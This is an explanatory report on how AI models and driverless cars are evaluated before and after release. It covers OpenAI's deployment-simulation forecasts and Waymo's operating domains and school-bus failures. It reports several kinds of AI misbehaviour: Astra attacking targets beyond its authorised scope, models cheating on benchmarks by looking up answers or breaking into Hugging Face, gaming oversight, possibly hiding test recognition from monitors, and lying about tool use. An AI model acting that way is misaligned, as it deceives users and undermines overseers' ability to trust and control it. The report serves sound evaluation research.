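Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being under test, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might assist misuse more often in real use than its tests suggested. It also offered the less worrying explanation that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse. If so, the model would make the same check in deployment and refuse there too, and the experiment would have disabled a useful safeguard. thezvi says it shouldn't be very hard to find out which explanation is right.

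Another common check is to discard the runs in which a model says that it is in a test. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated coding work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra had 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. This suggests that Astra's better record was not due to its mentioning tests more often than Sol. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which examined 15 models, a similar check also did not account for the main result. Neither check can remove runs in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

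Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Astra difficult security challenges in which it seemed to have internet access, but other models simulated everything it reached. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation.

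AISI doesn't yet know how far these suspicions influenced what Astra did. If it attacked only when it correctly recognised the targets as fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would treat real targets. This behaviour would be reassuring only if Astra never mistook a real target for a fake one. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits.

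### What the developers want and what the scorer rewards

A model can also do well on a test by working out how the scorer assigns points, possibly from the same evidence it could use to infer what the developers want. In the terms of inverse reward design, a model that infers only what earns points treats the proxy reward as the goal instead of as evidence of the true reward. Such a model could pass Lahiri's incomplete check by always returning an empty list.

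The two inferences also don't depend on test recognition in the same way. A model may detect that it is being tested and still do what the developers want. A model that has learned to satisfy automatic checks may also exploit a loophole in real work without test recognition playing any part.

NIST, the US standards institute, judges whether a model has cheated on an evaluation by what the evaluator intended. A solution the evaluator didn't intend makes the score misleading, even if the model broke no explicit rule and couldn't have known the solution was unwelcome. Whether the model meant to cheat is a separate question, which matters for how far users can trust it.

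Some models have looked up answers on Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. NIST reports that when Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, blocked access to the site, these models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic tested for cheating more directly by making benchmark tasks impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally did so more often.

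In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

OpenAI uses the word "metagaming" for reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. If the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result should mean, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming". Another model reads the written reasoning and assigns the label. OpenAI acknowledges that the label is an interpretation of the text and doesn't establish what caused the behaviour. It also warns that models may stop writing out such reasoning as training continues.

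These distinctions affect how to read one of Astra's best results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. On what appears to be the same test, the system card reports much more metagaming than in simulated coding work. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was intentionally impossible, while Sol also reasoned about OpenAI's decoy. Suspicion may therefore partly explain Astra's result. But Sol was also suspicious and still went after the decoy about half the time, so suspicion alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

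*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to relying on written reasoning at all. It argues that Astra, which solves these security tasks with far fewer words than Sol, probably recognises tests more often and writes this down less, perhaps by choice. OpenAI's findings give the first part of this argument some support, since Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The suggestion that Astra chooses to stay silent is more speculative, because a model that writes less will mention everything less often.

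Anthropic's assessments have drawn similar criticism. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's openness about its limits but argues that the card underestimates test recognition and misses reasoning the model doesn't write out. It adds that most of the evaluating models came from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The post concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but it doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

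OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it. The revised card warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should weigh that absence against the remaining failures, the evidence that the model recognizes tests and the limits of monitoring.

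## Testing a model on situations sampled from real use

Testers who write their own scenarios have to guess what users will do, and they often leave signs that let a system recognise it is being tested. A company that already has many users can avoid much of this by reusing what those users wrote. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) describes a method called deployment simulation, in which OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, has a new model write the next reply, and counts how often the new model misbehaves.

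The result is a forecast, such as 25 hateful replies in every 100,000, which OpenAI can compare with what happens after release. OpenAI can't check a score on deliberately hard cases this way, because the score doesn't estimate how often the model will fail in use. The two numbers can be far apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model gave unsafe answers to 17.8% of the hard prompts about harassment, but estimates from ordinary conversations that about 0.056% of the model's replies would break the harassment policy, before counting any safeguards outside the model.

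### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose people are using model Y and OpenAI is about to release model X. The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each one it keeps the conversation up to and including that message, which it calls the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. X writes the next reply, in a technical environment as close as possible to the real product.
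3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI wasn't already tracking.
4. OpenAI adds any important discoveries to its list of categories and fixes a grader for each, which is a prompt telling another language model what to look for. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders read a sample of X's real conversations, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

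Fixing the graders before the last step prevents OpenAI from adjusting its definition of harassment until the forecast looks right. It also means that the kinds of harassment a grader misses are left out of both the forecast and the rate measured after release. If a grader misses half of all harassment before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

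The method simulates only one reply, so it doesn't show how users would react to X or how X would then respond. Williams and colleagues say that in preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers excluded business customers, OpenAI employees, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

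For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 categories. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine concerned deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

### How the forecasts compared with real use

At the simplest level, a developer may want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their method, deployment simulation, with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", the hard cases in its Production Benchmarks. Those tests cover nine categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%).

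Three of the six misses by the challenging prompts concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores were tied and predicted no change. Without that category, deployment simulation would be right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times, a smaller gap than the percentages suggest. The ties still show a weakness of the older test, since a test that every model passes can't predict an increase. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, deployment simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

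Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of Williams and colleagues' published results for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
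| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, so OpenAI could have known before release that the rate would more than triple between models. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

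Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from differences between categories that persist from one model to the next. Extremist content, for example, is always rarer than concealed uncertainty, and any sensible forecast will reflect this. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

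The researchers' main statistical test also found no overall gain over that assumption. The test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of flagged replies. Deployment simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Without calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

Deployment simulation's forecasts were closer to the real rate than the old rate, GPT-5.2's, was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably regard large changes as the most important to predict. However, a developer learns which categories changed only after release, and before then can see only which forecasts differ from the old rate. In the published figures, eight forecasts differed from the old rate by a factor of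 at least 1.5, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of those categories.

Comparing two simulated rates is safer than comparing a simulated rate with a real one. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, which suggests almost no change. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 suggests a fall of about a third, but most of that difference comes from the simulation. Williams and colleagues compare simulated rates with each other to predict whether a rate will rise or fall, so a bias that affects both models equally cancels out.

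There is only suggestive evidence that deployment simulation forecasts rates better than the challenging prompts do. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and these gave p = 0.13. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but they had not looked at the outcomes. These gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and the final result was p = 0.047. They say readers shouldn't treat this result as confirmatory.

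### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because people have different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the environment in which the model runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations after release. They could then compare three rates:

- GPT-5.4's rate on prefixes from GPT-5.2, which was the forecast
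- GPT-5.4's simulated rate on prefixes from its own deployment
- GPT-5.4's real rate in that deployment

The two simulated rates use the same model and environment, so any difference between them comes from the prefixes. Any difference between the last two rates comes from the environment, because the model and the kind of conversation are the same. Dividing the forecast by the real rate gives the product of the two errors. If different prefixes double the estimate and a poor environment halves it, the errors cancel and the forecast matches the real rate only by luck.

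The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. This implies that the environment contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. They suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves real users, a problem they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, since a simulated web search may not return what the real one would have.

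This is fairly good news for OpenAI, because engineers can improve an environment before release but can't collect conversations that haven't happened. But it doesn't show that changes in use are generally harmless, because the experiment compared successive versions of one chat product, whose users were probably asking for much the same things.

Even those users vary. In the median category, the rate of misbehaviour changed more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during these periods, so differences among users can't explain all of the variation. Williams and colleagues had sampled prefixes from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent conversations might have given better predictions.

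### What an audit can discover

The forecasts cover only categories that already have a grader, so the method depends on the audit to find new kinds of misbehaviour. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the only new kind the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about that behaviour when they ran the audit.

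An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that any new misbehaviour occurred in at most about 0.003% of replies. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 examples on average, and very rarely fewer than ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour with at least ten examples, which one success can't establish.

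OpenAI has measured something similar for the system that monitors its coding agents. It removed one known category of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and checked whether the monitor still caught examples of it. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, the monitor would still have rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, but fewer than half at level 3, where they belonged. OpenAI's reviewers mostly read cases at levels 3 and 4, so a new kind of misbehaviour could trigger the monitor without reaching a person. OpenAI says it is adding stages to bring unusual cases at lower levels to reviewers' attention.

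### Whether the model takes the simulation for real use

Because real users wrote the prefixes, a simulated conversation should give a model little reason to think it is being tested. Williams and colleagues checked this by giving a separate copy of GPT-5.2 complete records of the model's work and asking whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy classified 98.9–100% of records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.12% of simulated conversations and 5.38% of real ones. The copy relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions.

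They also looked for signs in the model's own reasoning.

| Source of the conversations | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

Both rates were lower in simulation than in real use. A commenter on a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what prompts a model to mention a test in simulated conversations. A reply suggested tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, and said this was why the rate was lower in simulations without simulated tools. If so, the most natural-looking simulation may also lack some of the errors and surprises that affect behaviour in deployment.

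The similar rates are strong evidence that simulated conversations look more like real use than traditional tests do. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. Before a release, the new model has to continue conversations that an older model started, and it might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own. The researchers examined that case only for coding tasks, with GPT-5.5 continuing work that GPT-5.4 had started. The copy also had to sort conversations into real use and evaluation in general. A model with information about how OpenAI's simulations work could make a direct comparison, which would be harder to get wrong.

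### Simulating the tools an agent uses

An agent that works on a company's code may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and contacting other systems. Testers often can't reproduce the exact state of those systems later. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

OpenAI therefore uses another language model to invent the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

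- the record of what happened in the original task
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

To judge realism, researchers showed a GPT-5.4 model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the simulation was produced without the extra help, the model mistook it for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all of the help, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

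The researchers also had GPT-5.4 redo its own past tasks with simulated tools, and its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in the original runs. This check is more useful than testing whether the simulation fools a judge, because a continuation can look realistic and still make misbehaviour more or less likely. But the conditions favour the simulator, which can copy the real response when a model repeats a call from the original task. Williams and colleagues note that the original record helps less when the new model takes a very different path. A new model's unfamiliar failures may well begin on such a path.

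OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.5 and estimated that the model was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, such as treating existing work as its own or making changes when a user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this misalignment was minor, and serious cases made up 0.01% for both models. The paper presents these estimates as predictions and does not compare them with GPT-5.5's behavior after release. In the system card, OpenAI calls the version for ChatGPT conversations "still experimental" and says that its estimates sometimes have significant biases. For example, removing personal details from conversations may make a truthful reply look fabricated.

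This approach was later used to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated coding work. According to OpenAI, the comparison covered more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Only OpenAI can sample its users' private conversations, so nobody else can repeat the main experiment. Williams and colleagues tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a set of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT.

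GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. On average, the resulting estimates differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old, but an auditor who used them to choose between two models would still be wrong more than a third of the time.

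Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When the graders couldn't read it, the average error in the categories for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the analysis to five OpenAI models. The estimated rates had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of them. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real rate, although the conversations are older than the behaviour. The errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting,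 so the sample contains little of the long, tool-based work that agents now do.

Anyone can download WildChat, so it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behaviour in the replies. Eleven of those models had also been tested with Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models.

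This might mean that ordinary conversations reveal how models behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that common faults such as made-up facts may largely determine both rankings. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

### Whether it would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o

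OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o looked good in ordinary checks but quickly proved sycophantic in real use. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it. But the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track general progress than to stop a release. The update could therefore pass every test required for launch and still break one of OpenAI's own rules.

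Deployment simulation would have helped with part of this. A random sample of recent conversations would have included people asking for deeply personal advice, even if no one at OpenAI had thought to test for that. A change in the new model's tone could have shown up across far more replies than a few expert testers could examine.

Somebody would still have had to recognise the change as a fault. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, so it might not have had a grader for sycophancy either, and the audit would have had to count replies that users liked in the A/B test as misbehaviour. Some of the harm also develops over time, as a person acts on the encouragement and returns for more. A single new reply in an older model's conversation would show little of that. OpenAI found that in some cases the model's memories of a user made the flattery worse, so a simulation would have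 to include those memories too.

The GPT-5.4 results suggest that the method could miss a repeat of the GPT-4o failure even with a suitable grader, though this evidence covers only two categories and one release. Of the 20 categories, one of the closest to the GPT-4o problem is emotional reliance, which covers replies that encourage a harmful dependence on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues forecast 10.6 such replies per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's rate of 12.6, but the real rate was 32.1. For replies that reinforce delusional or paranoid beliefs, they forecast a rate of 3.1, and the real rate was 5.2.

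### Uses and disasters that old traffic does not contain

A new tool can create uses that no earlier conversation contains. Suppose a company lets its chatbot make bank transfers for the first time. People may have asked the old model how to make a transfer, but none of them expected it to move money. Testing the new model on those messages would reveal little about whether it sends money to the wrong account. Sampling more old conversations or reweighting them wouldn't help, as with any kind of task missing from a test.

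Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method can handle such a jump in capability. New products, world events and seasonal habits can also change what people ask. OpenAI's long-running model raises a related difficulty because its persistence was new. A simulation could have given it the same tasks as earlier models, but those models had given up, so their records would have contained no responses to the steps it took after the point where they stopped.

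Rare disasters are missing for a different reason, which is that simulations include too few conversations. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it. A chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce that failure about every ten days. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from dangerous situations and correcting for this afterwards, though this requires some idea of which situations are dangerous. Other researchers have used this approach for rare responses to single prompts.

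Attackers are a particular problem because they adapt. Old traffic contains attempts to get round the old model's safeguards. The new model may resist all of them but still fail once attackers learn its weaknesses. This is one reason OpenAI recommends deployment simulation as a supplement to red teaming and other targeted tests.

Some failures will appear only once people use the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how a reasoning model can find these afterwards by checking users' responses for signs that something has gone wrong. Deployment simulation can't provide this evidence because it stops before the user replies.

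## Limiting permission to the conditions the evidence covers

A developer who can't show that a system is safe everywhere may still be able to show that it is safe for some uses, and ask for permission to use it only for those. Such a bounded licence specifies the system's version, users, tasks, tools and surroundings, links each to evidence, and lists the changes that would end the permission or require it to be reconsidered.

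Mukundan and colleagues would have regulators require limits of this kind. Each institution would write a "Validity Case" setting out what it claims the system can do, the evidence for the claim, the changes that require new evidence, and who can suspend use. One of their examples is a system that drafts messages to patients for a clinician to review. Evidence for that use, they point out, doesn't establish that the system can safely advise patients by itself. A licence for the drafting system might look like this:

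| Boundary | What the licence permits | Evidence | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | One model with fixed instructions | Tests of that model with those instructions | A new model, fine-tuning or new instructions |
| Users | Clinicians at one clinic, who check every draft | A trial that counts the errors they miss | A second clinic, or staff who stop checking |
| Tasks | Replies about appointments and repeat prescriptions | A sample of the clinic's past messages | Any other kind of message |
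| Tools | Reading the patient's record | Tests with outdated and conflicting records | Permission to change records or send messages |
| Surroundings | Messages in English from current patients | Past messages from the same patients | Another language or a new group of patients |

The conditions for deployment must also cover who uses the system. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study by Bean and others in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The models did well when tested alone, but people who used them identified the relevant medical conditions less accurately than people who relied on their usual resources. Users can also make a system look better than it is. If clinicians correct a model's errors during a trial, the good results are evidence about the model and the clinicians together.

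The limits also have to affect what people do. Mukundan and colleagues warn that a restriction recorded only in technical documents may have little effect, and want it built into interfaces and staff procedures. In the clinic, leaving out the button that sends a draft unread would probably do more than a sentence in the manual forbidding this.

### Writing a domain for a driverless car

Makers of automated vehicles have used bounded permissions for years. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a vehicle's makers intend it to drive itself, such as the area, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) sets out the domain of the company's driverless taxis in California:

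- every type of road that a taxi service can reach, including freeways, rural roads and parking lots
- all speed limits
- all hours of the day and night
- all rain and fog, but no driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road
- the area shown on a map

A car that encounters conditions outside its limits should reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means a safe stop. Waymo can also tighten the limits temporarily, for example at certain hours or around certain road features.

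A precisely defined domain can still be much broader than the evidence, because it includes everything the list doesn't exclude. The statement doesn't mention school buses or roadworks, but the roads it covers have both, so the permission extends to them regardless of how well Waymo has tested for them.

### Testing and extending the domain

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate. It approved its current rules on 28 April 2026, according to Fredly's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company seeking its first deployment permit for ordinary cars to have driven at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. The company must also submit data on collisions and hard braking,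 describe its safety case, and certify that it has designed the cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside the domain. A company that wants to change its operating conditions needs an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles.

The mileage requirement is modest. If a system drives 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that failure's rate at about one in 17,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives 2 million miles a week, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), so at that limit it could have 120 such failures a week. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from the safety case.

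Waymo's domain grew in steps. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reports that in November 2025 the DMV extended it from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and roughly the city of Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California. A second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), then had to consider passengers and approved an updated passenger safety plan for the larger area and a new type of vehicle in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, dated 14 August 2026. Waymo says that its technology transfers well to new places but that it still validates the system in each one before removing the driver.

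Companies have no agreed way to decide when they have tested enough. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed nine testing experts from nine companies, which plan tests around the car's functions, its requirements and its operational design domain (ODD). The companies run large numbers of scenarios in simulation, and use real hardware, closed tracks and public roads to find what simulation misses. One interviewee described releasing a system in stages, with a mileage target for each, and another said it was hard to know how many miles are enough. The companies had ways to collect more scenarios, but no established method for telling when a collection covers the ODD. The system they test can also differ from the one on the road, because a model may behave differently once engineers have compressed it to run on a car's computer.

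Song and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can respond to the evidence by releasing the system, restricting its operational design domain (ODD), testing further or redesigning it. Nobody has yet tried the whole process in a real project. The researchers interviewed nine experts, seven of whom they recruited through their own contacts. None of the nine was based in the United States, so the interviews may not describe how Waymo works.

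### Stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars were also programmed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes how a software release dated 20 August 2025 brought these requirements into conflict. The release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Afterwards, a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing.

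The fleet passed 100 million miles in July, before that release, so all of those miles were evidence about earlier software. The buses and streets had not changed. In California, only the map in the written domain changed from March to November 2025, although the faulty release went to every driverless car in the fleet. If a licence specifies places, speeds and weather but no software version, its wording can stay the same while the system it covers changes.

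Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, soon after the release reached most of the fleet. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix in stages on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating there while children boarded and left buses, until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the district said Waymo refused. By 1 December the district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least eight of the district's unexplained.

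A later case shows how a fallback can fail. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal transport investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus, the first vehicle to do so, and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, so the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

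In November 2026 the federal regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March. The regulator has not yet reached a finding. Waymo reported no collisions from the original fault, but the Austin district described a car passing a bus while a student was still in the road, having just crossed in front of the car.

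Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when there is proof that its cars are breaking traffic rules. The district had in effect proposed limiting Waymo's permission to fewer hours, with the same cars on the same streets. Waymo already adjusts its operations by time of day in California, so it probably could have done so in Austin too. But there seems to have been no rule agreed in advance for when to narrow the service.

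### Limits the car can recognise

Incidents at construction zones led California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to bar driverless Waymo cars from all the state's freeways. Waymo began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. It suspended them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In November 2026, three cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101, and another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV imposed the ban on 11 November, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

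A limit on use is much more dependable when software can enforce it without using the ability in doubt. A rule against entering construction zones would have relied on the ability that was failing, whereas a car can use its map to determine whether a road is a freeway. This is a reason to ban all freeway driving, even though roadworks are only part of it.

Fallbacks also need testing under the conditions that will trigger them. Stopping is a cautious response to something unfamiliar, but like any worst-case plan, it relies on a judgment about what is harmless. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars couldn't cope with unlit traffic lights, and they froze and blocked other vehicles (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). A test of a single car might have recorded a safe stop and missed the problems that can arise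 when one cause stops many cars at once.

### Reading the record after release

Monitoring produces large amounts of data, but usually for purposes other than proving safety. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, discuss the reports on crashes and driver interventions that US regulators collect. These reports help regulators notice incidents, but they don't show which company's cars are safer, because companies drive different distances on different roads and learn of incidents in different ways. Lin and colleagues ask evaluators to begin with the claim they want to make, then state what outcome they will measure, how many opportunities it had to occur, under what conditions, and who controls the data. Their proposal is conceptual, and they have not tried it on real data.

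Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, but that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to record the violation. The Austin bus in the January incident had cameras to catch passing vehicles, but other buses may not. A count of how many stopped buses the cars had met would be more useful. If the cars had stopped properly for 300 and passed none, the rule of three would put the violation rate below about 1% of encounters, regardless of how many miles the fleet had driven.

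Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers do, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. NPR reports that two independent analyses supported the general claim that the cars are safer. The cars could be safer overall and still handle school buses badly, because a crash rate averaged over all driving is a poor measure of performance in one uncommon situation. Lin and colleagues add that the company with the best data often has an interest in the result. They would still involve such companies, because outsiders may be unable to do the analysis without them, but would have them disclose their methods and let others check the work where possible.

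### Connecting tests to use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It is useful because it sets out the assumptions between a test result and a decision to deploy. For school buses, the main claim might be that a car in Austin stays stopped until the bus turns off its lights and pulls in its stop arm. The claim would depend on several others:

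- The car recognises the signals in the light and weather it will meet.
- No other function makes it move off early.
- Remote assistants answer its questions correctly.
- The software on the road is the version that passed.

A test of whether the car recognises buses supports only the claim about signals. The August release caused an existing function to make cars move off early, and the January incident was a failure by a remote assistant. With this list, Waymo's engineers would have known to check more than prediction when they changed the prediction software, but not which function might interfere. The claim that no other function interferes is very hard to test.

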